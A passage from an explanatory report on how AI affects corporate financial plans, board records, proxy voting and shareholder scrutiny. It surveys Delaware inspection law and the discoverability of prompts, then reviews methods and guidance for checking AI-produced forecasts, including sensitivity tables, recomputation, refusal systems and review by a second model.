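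Accounts differ on how much the tool determines JPMorgan's votes. Fortune (2026) wrote that JPMorgan would rely solely on it. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) says it gives recommendations to portfolio managers, and The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* describes it as a source of data that managers use to guide their votes. In the last two accounts, a person still casts the vote. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the switch would be complete in the first quarter of 2026, before most American companies hold their annual meetings.

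JPMorgan could probably have done this with people. At two hours per meeting, 3,000 meetings take 6,000 hours, or about 12 people working full-time for the three busiest months, which is a small expense for a manager of $7 trillion. A small fund could not afford that, so AI may change voting more at smaller investors, which have had to either follow an adviser or hardly analyse the vote at all. Bryan McGannon of the investor association US SIF told The Daily Upside that AI could also help new proxy advisers enter the market.

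The established advisers are changing too. Glass Lewis plans to end its standard voting recommendations by 2027, according to Zonebourse's *JPMorgan se détourne des cabinets de conseil en vote*. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to increase oversight of both advisers, which he accused of pursuing political agendas. The move away from them therefore has both political and technical causes.

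Asset managers that take the analysis in-house may lose a safeguard against conflicts of interest. Daly recalls that the SEC once treated outsourcing votes as a way for managers to avoid their own conflicts. An asset manager that belongs to a bank may have to vote on the directors of a company that is also the bank's client, and an internal AI tool doesn't offer the independence of an outside adviser. Investors may also lose a second opinion. Before 2025, ISS supported 61% of environmental proposals and Glass Lewis 25%, so a client who compared them would often have seen a disagreement worth examining. Whether comparing AI tools will reveal equally useful disagreements depends on how similar their models, data and voting instructions are.

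### What a shareholder can inspect in Delaware

A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing can ask to see the company's documents before deciding whether to sue. Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law governs this books-and-records inspection. Before 2025, Delaware courts had gradually extended it beyond formal documents to emails and text messages (Cooley, 2025). The legislature narrowed it in March 2025. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) notes that the old rules still apply to demands made on or before 17 February 2025.

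The Delaware Code now lists what counts as books and records. For a financial plan, the important items are:

- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action they took;
- materials that the board or a committee received in connection with its actions;
- communications to shareholders generally over the past three years;
- annual financial statements for the past three years.

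A shareholder requesting company documents must act in good faith, have a proper purpose, describe that purpose and the documents with reasonable particularity, and ask only for documents specifically related to that purpose. A shareholder investigating wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it. A disappointing acquisition alone would probably not be enough. The company can redact unrelated passages and restrict what the shareholder does with the rest.

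In the acquisition case, this would give the shareholder the plan itself. The investment case falls within the list because it went to the board and the board acted on it, and the statute sets no three-year limit for board materials. The shareholder could read the growth rate, see the paper's sources for it, and compare the forecast with the results. The minutes might show whether any director questioned the rate. The shareholder would also learn that a model had proposed the rate if the paper disclosed it.

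The shareholder would not normally see how the finance department arrived at the plan. If the department ran the forecast eight times and sent the board the most favourable result, the other seven are not board materials, and neither are the prompts, the drafts or the version of the model. A court can order other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are "necessary and essential" to the purpose. That is hard to do for a prompt nobody outside the company has seen. It would be easier if the minutes recorded the finance chief saying she had chosen among several AI forecasts, because the shareholder could then identify the missing ones.

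Under another exception, a court may order a company that has no board minutes to produce their "functional equivalent", which could plausibly include an AI transcript of the meeting. The exception doesn't mention board materials, so it would not require a company that approved the purchase on an oral presentation to produce a substitute for the missing paper.

Directors have a broader right under the same section. They can examine the books and records, as well as "other corporate records", for a purpose reasonably related to their role. A non-executive director who wanted to see the other seven forecasts before voting would therefore have a legal basis for requesting them, while a shareholder would probably have to sue first.

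### Minutes as evidence

Because inspection now centres on formal records, their contents and omissions matter more. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a company told a shareholder that any other documents he had requested either didn't exist or were privileged. Duane Morris explains that the Delaware court then drew inferences in his favour, partly from what the minutes left out. If the minutes of the acquisition meeting don't mention the growth rate, a judge may assume early in a lawsuit that nobody discussed it.

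Companies therefore have a reason to keep good records. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) says that companies with thorough and consistent board records will benefit most from the amendment. A company can also require that every document it gives the shareholder be treated as part of any later complaint, so the judge can read the passages the shareholder didn't quote.

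AI makes such documentation easy to produce. A system can draft minutes stating that directors "considered the principal assumptions" when in fact one director asked a single question about growth. Detailed minutes used to suggest that somebody had followed the discussion closely enough to write them, but now they are good evidence only after an attentive person has corrected them.

Law firms worry more about AI recording too much. Skadden warns that transcripts and AI-drafted minutes capture remarks that traditional minutes deliberately omit, and may not show that a director was joking. Goodwin's *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI* (2026) adds that a company with both a transcript and short approved minutes has two accounts of the same meeting, which exposes it to the claim that it sanitised the official one. Goodwin recommends treating the approved minutes as the only official record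 and not keeping a verbatim transcript.

Both firms also fear that directors will speak less freely if a system records every word. *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes* (Philip-Katyal, 2026) identifies a more specific risk, that transcription may discourage directors from challenging management's assumptions. A new director might not ask a basic question about customer contracts if a transcript could later make her look uninformed. Transcription might also lead some directors to ask more questions, since a transcript would protect those who had asked. Skadden and Goodwin rely on professional judgment and cite no measurements. A comparison of the questions directors ask with and without transcription would be better evidence than further legal opinion.

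### Prompts and chat logs in a lawsuit

A lawsuit gives shareholders much wider access. Section 220 does not affect the right to discovery, the procedure by which each side obtains relevant documents from the other, so emails, drafts and prompts become available in principle. But the shareholder usually has to survive the company's motion to dismiss first, using little more than public information and the inspected records.

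Chat logs can be revealing evidence in court. Skadden describes a 2026 Delaware ruling that quoted a chief executive's conversations with a chatbot, in which he asked for help avoiding an earnout, a further payment of up to $250m to the sellers of a business. The court used the conversations as evidence of his motive and noted that some logs had disappeared. In the acquisition case, a judge would learn more from a prompt asking for "growth assumptions that justify 1,800m" than from the growth rate itself.

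Legal privilege may not keep such prompts out of court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York held that documents a defendant had created with a public AI tool were neither confidential legal communications nor protected preparation for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a court in Michigan protected the AI queries of a woman representing herself. The cases leave open how far executives can protect prompts about legal matters. An analyst building a forecast has little basis for claiming privilege because she isn't seeking legal advice.

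| Record | Inspection under section 220 | Discovery in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Investment case the board approved | Yes | Yes |
| AI summary that was part of the board pack | Yes, if the board acted on the pack | Yes |
| Approved minutes | Yes | Yes |
| AI transcript of the meeting | Doubtful if minutes exist, possible if they don't | If relevant and still in existence |
| Prompts, drafts, model version and rejected forecasts | Only under the strict exception | If relevant and still in existence |
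| A director's private chatbot session | Unlikely | If relevant and still in existence |

The entries for AI records follow from the statute's wording and from Skadden's and Goodwin's analyses of discovery, not from rulings on AI-made financial plans.

Many of these records may no longer exist by the time anyone asks for them. Skadden and Goodwin accept routine deletion, but say it must stop when a lawsuit becomes likely. The company then has to impose a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve everything relevant, including AI output. A shareholder's formal inspection demand would often be a sign that a lawsuit is likely. But the demand might arrive two years after the purchase, and a company that deletes prompts every 90 days would by then have deleted the ones used for the forecast.

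Goodwin recommends business tools whose provider, where possible, stores neither prompts nor answers. This is good advice for a board that wants to protect confidential papers, but it also means that nobody can later establish how the system produced a forecast unless the company kept its own copy of the prompts and answers. Consumer tools can leave more records. In a copyright dispute, a federal court ordered a large AI provider to preserve even conversations that users had deleted, but the order excluded customers with business agreements.

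The law firms' advice therefore conflicts somewhat with shareholder scrutiny. Their clients are companies, which risk having a careless prompt quoted against them. But a shareholder who wants to know why the plan assumed 3% growth needs the records that the company has good legal reasons to delete. The conflict is weaker for forecasts than for transcripts, because a company can keep the inputs, assumptions and rejected versions of a plan without recording everything its directors say.

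### When AI is on both sides

Scrutiny could take much less effort if AI writes a company's reports and investors use AI to read them. A shareholder with a few hundred shares can't reasonably spend a weekend on an annual report, but can ask an AI system whether the company has changed its accounting policies. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* describes an AlphaSense tool that answers this kind of question with citations, so that the user can check the original passage. One careful reader can also be enough to expose a problem. A single academic exposed the invented references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government, and tools that make checking easier increase the number of people who might find similar errors.

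Small investors may overestimate what they have learned from AI. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites an experiment by Croom in which talking to an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their information more than it improved their judgment. It also distinguishes between finding a disclosure and using it to assess a company. A model might find a customer contract when an investor asks about it, yet ignore the contract when the same investor asks whether to buy the shares. Specific questions are safer than requests for a verdict, but investors need to know what to ask.

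Companies can also test their reports on the systems that investors use. AlphaSense's customers, for example, include Apple, Amazon and Pfizer as well as asset managers. Dunshee, who writes for company lawyers, suggests that the list of what investors look for with AI might help companies write their own prompts. Much of this is useful because companies can correct inconsistencies they find in their drafts, but they can also rewrite an awkward passage until the system stops flagging it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) proposes that regulators detect such tailoring by having ChatGPT and Gemini score how far a company has optimised its reports for machines. The trial covered only 80 reports from 20 large companies, and the scores are language models' judgments.

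The danger grows if investors' models all miss the same things. Suppose three investors each use a model that overlooks a buried warning 10% of the time. All three will miss it in one case in 1,000 if the models fail independently, but in one case in ten if they fail on the same passages. For the market as a whole, variety among models can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the best one.

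The evidence is mixed on how similar different models' failures are. Seven agents in the *MBABench-2.0* test gave the same wrong figure for a company's cash movement, which suggests common weaknesses. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how language models derive different measures from identical text. Both can be true, since models may disagree about how optimistic a report is and still all overlook the same footnote. An investor can reduce the risk of shared errors by using models from different developers.

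### Telling investors that AI prepared a forecast

Companies now write a lot about AI in their annual reports, mostly as a business topic or a risk. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* counted 55 companies in its sample that mentioned AI in 2019, and its headline puts the increase since then at 700%. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 30,000 American filings in which mentions of AI risk grew steeply but descriptions of what companies were doing about it stayed generic. Shareholders can't learn from such passages whether the growth rate assumed in an acquisition came from an AI model.

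American securities law prohibits materially misleading statements, and under the SEC's filing rules, management should have a reasonable basis for the projections it publishes. Both rules apply however a company prepares a forecast. A company that credits its "experienced planning team" with a forecast that a model produced could therefore face legal trouble even without a rule about AI. An executive who can't explain where a projected figure came from would also struggle to show a reasonable basis for it. But a company can satisfy both rules without saying who or what calculated the forecast. Section 220 gives shareholders access to documents but doesn't require companies to record how they made them.

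In an experiment reported in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025), managers judged whether analysts had used GPT to write research briefs. Without disclosure, managers suspected GPT in 78% of the cases where analysts had used it and 73% of those where they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. When analysts had to disclose their use, the figures were 84% and 44%. Disclosure clearly helped, but managers still often suspected GPT in work written without it. Shareholders would have at least as much reason to doubt a company's statement that people had prepared its forecast, unless someone independent could verify it.

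## Technical methods for checking an AI-produced plan

A reviewer can test a forecast without knowing whether a person or a machine prepared it. Suppose the investment case for the 1,800m acquisition values the target at 2,000m, based on 100m of cash next year, 3% annual growth and a discount rate of 8%. That valuation could contain any of the four errors discussed earlier, and no single method catches all of them: a faulty discounting formula, a one-off tax refund in the starting cash, a growth rate without evidence behind it, or a missing customer contract.

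| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from each figure to its source | A figure that isn't in the accounts | A real figure with the wrong meaning | Questions about company filings |
| Live model with visible assumptions | A buried or fixed growth rate | Whether the rate is reasonable | Spreadsheets that AI agents built |
| Recomputation by separate code | The discounting error | Wrong inputs | Figures from filings, single-formula questions |
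| Sensitivity table | An assumption that decides the outcome | Anything nobody varies | Indirectly, by putting extreme inputs into AI-built spreadsheets |
| Past forecasts against results | Habitual optimism | What is new about this target | Share returns and public events |
| Refusal to calculate | Missing, impossible or ambiguous inputs | A plausible wrong input | Single-formula questions |
| Review by a second AI model | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors that both models make | Mostly software, research papers and language tasks |

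### Links from figures to sources

A figure's provenance is the record of the data, assumptions, system and person it came from. The simplest form links each number in the plan to the source page that contains it. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that records the company, filing and page behind each piece of evidence, and *FinGround* (2026) traces evidence to the row and column of a table.

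A figure can appear in the source and still not mean what an AI agent says it means. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three AI agents 540 questions about American company filings. They checked separately whether each figure's digits matched the source and whether the figure meant what the agent claimed. In one answer, GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of Take-Two Interactive. The filing did contain that number, but it was the holding of one firm in the group, which held 2,854,645 shares in total.

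Errors of this kind, which Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account", made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims. They affected about 5% of GPT-6 Astra's scorable figures, 6% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 15% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. The rates were lower for ordinary financial statements, at 0.7% to 5.4%, but more than half of the group totals had the error. These rates depend on an automatic scorer. Correcting the scorer's faults raised the share of Claude's figures that passed the check on meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to Claude's answers.

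The tax refund in the acquisition plan would be such an error. The accounts show 110m and the link works, but the valuation needs cash that recurs every year, so someone has to read the note beside the figure. A link for the 3% growth rate might lead to an industry report where 3% is the growth rate of the whole market. The missing contract has no figure in the plan, so it has no link.

Software that corrects unsupported figures introduces some new errors. In the *FinGround* test, corrections introduced an error in about 4% of answers that needed one correction and 14% of those that needed three or more. Zhu and colleagues propose a system that releases a number only after confirming its meaning, but they have not built one.

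### Live models in place of finished documents

In a live model, each assumption sits in one labelled cell, and every result recalculates when someone changes it. For example, a director might change the growth rate from 3% to 2% and see the valuation fall from 2,000m to 1,667m. If the valuation stays at 2,000m, it doesn't depend on the growth rate shown.

AI agents often fail to build such models. For example, Poeltl and colleagues required that formulas contain no typed-in numbers and that one labelled date set the whole timeline, so that postponing a transaction means changing a single cell. On their ten-year valuation task, 11 of the 14 agents that didn't use the researchers' own software built a fixed timeline instead. The Excel add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic often left out sources for assumptions and notes explaining formulas. Even the top-ranked agent never named its key inputs.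 Every agent had received written house standards, so a company can't assume that instructions alone will produce a model it can review.

A live model also shows only the rows its builder included. If the target's sales appear as a single line, a director cannot remove the largest customer from the model. Asking for sales by customer would do more to reveal the contract than repeatedly changing the growth rate.

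### Recomputation

Recomputation means calculating a result again from its inputs, independently of whoever first produced it. Suppose a plan values a business from cash flow of 100m next year, growing 3% a year forever and discounted at 8%. The reviewer takes these inputs from the plan and writes separate code for the valuation. If the original formula discounts every year's cash by one year too few, the plan shows 2,160m and the new code gives 2,000m, so the reviewer can see there is an error.

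The same code also confirms a valuation of 1,667m if the growth rate is 2%, because recomputation tests only whether the valuation follows from its inputs. The evidence for the growth rate itself is in the target's sales history, its contracts and its competitors' plans. Somebody has to judge whether this evidence supports 3%, and well-informed people may disagree.

Zhu and colleagues had both a financial analyst and a programmer check their answer key. The analyst reviewed an earlier version and found 33 of 853 entries wrong, which the researchers then corrected. The programmer, who had never seen their code, rebuilt the calculations from the written rules and matched 443 of 444 sampled values. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the match showed that the code followed the rules, but not that the rules interpreted the filings correctly. A finance department's check with a second program has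 the same limitation if that program starts from the first program's reading of the task.

### Which assumption reverses the decision?

A sensitivity table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. For a board, the most useful version shows how far each assumption can move before the target is worth less than its price:

| Assumption | In the plan | Target worth exactly 1,800m at | Room for error |
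|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 3% | 2.44% | 0.56 percentage points |
| Cash next year | 100m | 90m | 10% |
| Discount rate | 8% | 8.56% | 0.56 percentage points |

Directors can then ask what could cause a change of that size. The purchase no longer pays if the largest customer leaves in the second year and the target loses more than about 10.5% of its cash as a result. The table doesn't include the contract, but it gives directors a reason to ask whether any customer is that large.

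Management can make the table look reassuring by choosing a narrow range. If growth varies only between 2.5% and 3.5%, the values run from 1,818m to 2,222m, all above the price. Changing one assumption at a time can also hide a problem. Growth of 2.7% gives 1,887m and starting cash of 95m gives 1,900m, but both together give 1,792m, which is below the price.

Finance departments used sensitivity tables long before AI. Poeltl and colleagues test one precondition for these tables, that the workbook still functions with extreme but plausible inputs. Their benchmark doesn't measure whether directors make better decisions with such a table.

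### Comparing past forecasts with results

Suppose management's last four acquisition plans assumed growth of 3%, 4%, 3% and 5%, and the businesses actually grew by 2%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 3%. The plans were too high by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 3% growth assumed in the current plan gives 1.75%, at which the target is worth 1,600m. Four deals are too few to justify this exact correction, but they are enough to require management to explain why this forecast should be more accurate. The comparison requires the original plans, and it gives no information about this target's contract.

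A new AI system has no record of past forecasts. Testing it on old acquisitions can be misleading, because it may have learned the outcomes from its training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested three language models on 568 forecasting questions, repeated its main analysis on 414 questions that showed no signs of this problem. A company can avoid the problem by saving the system's forecasts now and scoring them once the outcomes are known, though by then the company will probably be using a different model.

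### VerifiQuant: when to refuse a number

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a question supports a numerical answer before calculating one, whereas most software returns a number whenever its formula runs. The system uses a library of 250 "contracts", which are machine-readable descriptions of financial formulas. Each contract specifies when its formula applies, the inputs it needs, the limits on those inputs and the conventions a question might leave unspecified. It also contains the code for the calculation.

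The loan contract, for example, requires the amount borrowed, the annual interest rate and the term in years. The rate must be a decimal, so the system stops if someone enters 6 to mean 6%. If an entry below 1 is ambiguous, the system requests clarification instead, since 0.5 could mean 50% or 0.5%.

The system works through five stages:

1. Scope: a language model looks for a contract that fits the question, and stops if none does or if the user's aim is unclear.
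2. Inputs: the model copies the values from the text, and ordinary code checks that none is missing.
3. Boundaries: ordinary code checks the values against the contract's limits.
4. Ambiguity: the model judges whether the question leaves open a convention that the contract lists.
5. Calculation: the contract's own code produces the number.

If a question fails a stage, the system returns an explanation of what is wrong or missing, although some ambiguities only add a warning to the answer. The system also records the contract, the input values and the checks, so a reviewer can see why it did or did not calculate an answer.

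A contract for the formula that values the target could catch several mistakes. It would require a growth rate if the plan had none. It would reject growth of 9% with a discount rate of 8%, because the formula then gives a meaningless value of minus 10,000m. It could also require the plan to state whether the 100m is last year's cash or next year's. At 3% growth, the valuation is 2,060m if it is last year's and 2,000m if it is next year's.

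Ko and colleagues tested the system on 250 valid questions and 80 "traps" made by damaging valid ones. Twenty traps lacked an input, 20 contained an impossible value, 20 left a convention unspecified, and 20 asked for something outside the system's scope. The comparison systems used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and searched the same contracts, but had the model write its own program for each calculation.

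| System | Traps answered with a number | Valid questions answered | Valid questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a program | 48.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Same, with the checks described in one prompt | 27.5% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| Same checks in separate stages, with the contract's text | 8.8% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 84.0% | 81.2% |

VerifiQuant accepted far fewer malformed questions than the single-prompt system, mostly because it detected ambiguity more often. It answered 22% of the ambiguous traps with a number, while the single-prompt system answered 80%. Both systems detected missing inputs easily. The third row shows that the improvement came from checking in stages against a specific contract. Running the contract's code instead of programs written by the model mainly let VerifiQuant answer more valid questions, because the model's programs sometimes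 failed to run.

However, VerifiQuant also left 16% of the valid questions unanswered. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common malformed questions are. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of 1,000 requests are malformed. VerifiQuant would let through about 5 unjustified numbers, compared with about 14 for the system with one prompt. But it would also refuse about 152 valid requests instead of 67, or roughly ten extra refusals for each unjustified number it prevents. Real malformed questions may be easier or harder to detect than the traps. A finance department might accept the extra refusals for a 1,800m purchase but not for routine reports.

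VerifiQuant gave wrong numbers on 2.8% of the valid questions, compared with 0.9% for the system with one prompt, so it was not more accurate when it did answer. The test also favoured VerifiQuant, because the researchers generated its contracts from the same questions used in the test. When they removed the matching contracts for 199 questions, VerifiQuant answered only 7% correctly, while the plain program-writing system answered 95% correctly.

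In a further test, five people with financial training labelled 80 new questions without seeing the contracts. They decided that 46 should not get a plain numerical answer. VerifiQuant gave a number for 4 of these and the single-prompt system gave one for 6, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 34 answerable questions, VerifiQuant answered 7 and the single-prompt system answered 22.

For the acquisition, VerifiQuant's most important limit is that it doesn't check where an input came from. A growth rate of 3% passes every stage because it is present, possible and unambiguous. Ko and colleagues list identifying the source of every input as a future step. A company could then require evidence before the system accepts a growth rate, but someone would still have to judge that evidence.

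### Review by a second AI model

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same errors as the first, like the investors' models discussed earlier. If two models each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If half of the first model's misses are shared, 5% do. Each model still catches 90% of errors in both cases, so a company can't tell from their separate scores how many errors both will miss.

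Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated another model's confident mistakes in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

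Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how short texts relate to each other. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With k = 9 models and ρ = 0.391, this gives about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number of independent votes above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used other tasks and models, finds that ten AI judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones and that changing the model family or the prompt does not remove the shared errors.

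The problem may be worse for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three forecasts with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. If all three models forecast 3% growth, directors have learned little more than if they had asked one.

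A second model is more useful for finding mistakes than for voting on an answer, because only one reviewer needs to find a mistake for an investigation to start. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. All seven missed errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper, similar to the missing customer contract. He did not count false alarms, which also increase with each added reviewer.

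It is less clear that the second reviewer has to be a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

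### Planting known errors

A company can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in a copy of an old plan and counting how many they find. The result helps it judge whether a report of no errors means that a plan is sound or that the reviewers missed its mistakes. For an acquisition plan, the company could change a discounting formula, add a one-off refund to the starting cash, raise the growth rate without evidence and delete a paragraph about a customer contract.

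He, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on financial documents in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planting 4,123 errors in 973 documents, most of them Chinese. One type of error was a contradiction between distant passages, such as growth given as 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table. Human reviewers found 44% of the errors that took this kind of financial reasoning to detect, and about 85% of the passages they flagged were real errors. GPT-4o, an old model that had also generated the errors, found 57%, but only 28% of its flags were correct. It would have looked like the better reviewer if the test had counted only the errors found.

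Small tests can be misleading about how well AI models check spreadsheets. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), the best model found all 12 errors in a simple spreadsheet and the weakest found 4. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) used valuation and merger workbooks averaging 21 sheets and required models to repair errors as well as find them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected about half of the affected cells on average and fully repaired 12 of 100 workbooks. Newer models may do better.

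Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. Poeltl and colleagues' AI judge missed about 11% of the violations in agents' actual workbooks but only 3.4% of those planted to test it.

With that caution, a company can use the result to estimate how many errors remain. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 80%. If they also find 8 real errors, the plan probably contained about 10, so about 2 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would leave between 1 and 6 real errors undetected. More would remain if the real errors were harder to spot than the planted ones.

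The size of a planted error also affects how often reviewers catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos noticed 29% of the planted errors that were two points off, compared with 55% of those that were four points off. Raising the growth rate from 2% to 3% is a small change on the page, but it reverses the acquisition decision. A test with only large, obvious errors would therefore not show whether reviewers can catch a small one that changes the decision.

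## Proposed rules and procedures for boards, managers and auditors

A company that knows how to recalculate a forecast or plant errors in an old plan still has to decide who does this work, who may send a plan back, and what to tell the directors about it. Regulators, professional bodies and law firms have published plenty of guidance on AI in companies since 2025. Most of it is advice, and much of it covers uses of AI other than preparing financial plans.

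### Certified accounts and uncertified plans

The duty of care binds directors whether or not AI prepared their papers, but it is general. American law is much more specific about published accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Three of its sections matter most here:

- Section 302: the chief executive and the finance chief sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also certify that they have set up and evaluated controls, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses.
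- Section 404: management assesses the company's internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor gives an opinion on it too.
- Section 906: an officer who wilfully certifies a report, knowing that it breaks the rules, faces a fine of up to $5m and up to 20 years in prison.

These duties don't depend on who or what calculated a figure. The words "to their knowledge" protect an honest officer from an error nobody told her about, but they help her less with the certificate on controls. If an AI agent posts entries that nobody checks, the company may have a serious control weakness even in a year when every entry is correct.

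COSO is a committee of five American accounting and auditing associations, and most American companies use its 2013 framework for their section 404 assessment. Under its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), management relies on AI when it uses the AI's output as evidence that a control works. For example, a manager relies on AI if she approves journal entries after looking only at the AI's matching of entries to documents. If she redoes the matching herself for all or a sample of the entries, she isn't relying on it.

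When management relies on AI, COSO expects the company to keep the prompt, the configuration and the model version. This conflicts with lawyers' advice to delete prompts on a schedule, unless the company's retention policy treats the finance department's prompts differently from a director's notes.

Most internal plans fall outside these requirements. Internal control over financial reporting concerns a company's published accounts, which don't include the forecast behind the 1,800m acquisition. The certificates accompany annual and quarterly reports, so they don't cover the announcement of the acquisition either.

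The forecast can later affect the accounts. After the purchase, the company has to test whether goodwill (the part of the price above the value of the target's identifiable net assets) has lost value, and it often uses a cash-flow forecast to do so. If 2% growth now looks realistic, the target is worth 1,667m and the company may have to write off about 133m. The auditor examines the growth rate at that point, after the sellers have been paid.

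British rules go a little further. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards are expected to declare whether their material controls worked, including operational ones, for financial years that began in 2026 or later. A board could treat its procedure for approving acquisitions as a material control. But the board decides which controls are material, and a company may depart from the Code if it explains why.

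### What the guidance documents ask for

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates British auditors. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers the AI tools that audit firms use, not the figures that their clients produce with AI. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) calls the guidance a world first for audit regulators. In 2024 the American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), issued a staff report on how firms were trying out generative AI. The report added no requirements, but the PCAOB's existing standards require auditors to evaluate the significant assumptions behind estimates in the accounts.

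The AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* draws on interviews with Australian directors and experts. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Digital Boardroom Governance* mainly covers record-keeping, including which version counts if a recording, a transcript and the approved minutes differ.

| Guidance | Written for | Main content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSO | Managers and auditors | Named owners, qualified reviewers, sources and model version in decision papers, forecasts compared with results | Voluntary |
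| FRC | Technical teams at audit firms | Testing of each AI tool, competent reviewers, staff training | Advice on meeting binding standards |
| PCAOB standards | American auditors | Evaluation of assumptions behind accounting estimates | Binding |
| Goodwin | Boards and their lawyers | Approved tools, access limits, human verification, deletion schedules | Law-firm advice |
| AICD | Australian directors | Reading the papers themselves, secure tools, a register of AI use | Voluntary |
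| Chartered Governance Institute | Boards and company secretaries | Recordings, transcripts, board papers, legal privilege | Professional guidance |
| OECD principles | Governments and companies | Directors' access to information and outside advice | Non-binding |

Of these documents, only COSO's deals in any detail with forecasts that management makes with AI. It is also the only one that comes close to recommending that management tell directors which assumptions came from a model.

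This guidance rests mostly on professional judgment. COSO illustrates its controls with short cases from unnamed companies, and the FRC uses a hypothetical audit firm. Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, notes that the FRC was not responding to audit failures it had found. AICD says its resource is meant to stimulate discussion, not to set out better practice. The few relevant experiments come from other sources.

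### Telling the board what AI did

COSO recommends that a decision paper based on an AI forecast state its sources, the model version and the known limitations. AICD wants the company's AI register to include use by management, committees and the board. But the register lists systems, so a director can't use it to find out whether a model chose the 3% growth rate in a forecast.

A more useful statement would appear next to the figure. In the acquisition plan, it might say that a language model produced eight forecasts between 1.8% and 3.2%, that the head of planning chose 3% after comparing them with the target's sales history, and that nobody has yet spoken to the sales department. The FRC's website has a good example in the notice above the web version of its guidance, which says that an AI tool converted the text from a PDF, that no human verified the result, and that readers should use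 the PDF as the official version.

The main objection is that labels may change little, as with the simulated boards that trusted AI and ignored an "AI-generated" label. Labels will also become less informative as more papers carry them. This is a good argument against a one-line label, but a weaker one against a statement that gives directors something to ask about. A director who reads that nobody has spoken to the sales department can request that conversation, and would find it harder to argue later that she had no reason to enquire.

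Management has a motive to keep its statement about AI use vague, and directors can't verify the statement from the board paper alone. An internal auditor could compare a few statements a year with the AI tool's records. In an experiment, disclosure helped managers recognise AI-assisted work, but recognising it is only the first step towards a better decision.

### Someone who can defend the growth rate

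Most guidance recommends naming a responsible person but differs on what that person is responsible for. COSO recommends that each AI tool have an owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. Clayton Utz's *AI governance, risk management, and director duties* advises appointing a senior executive for AI risk as a whole. Pantelides makes the executive who presents a board paper responsible for it. None of these roles requires the person to know the reasons for a plan's assumptions, such as why it assumes 3% growth.

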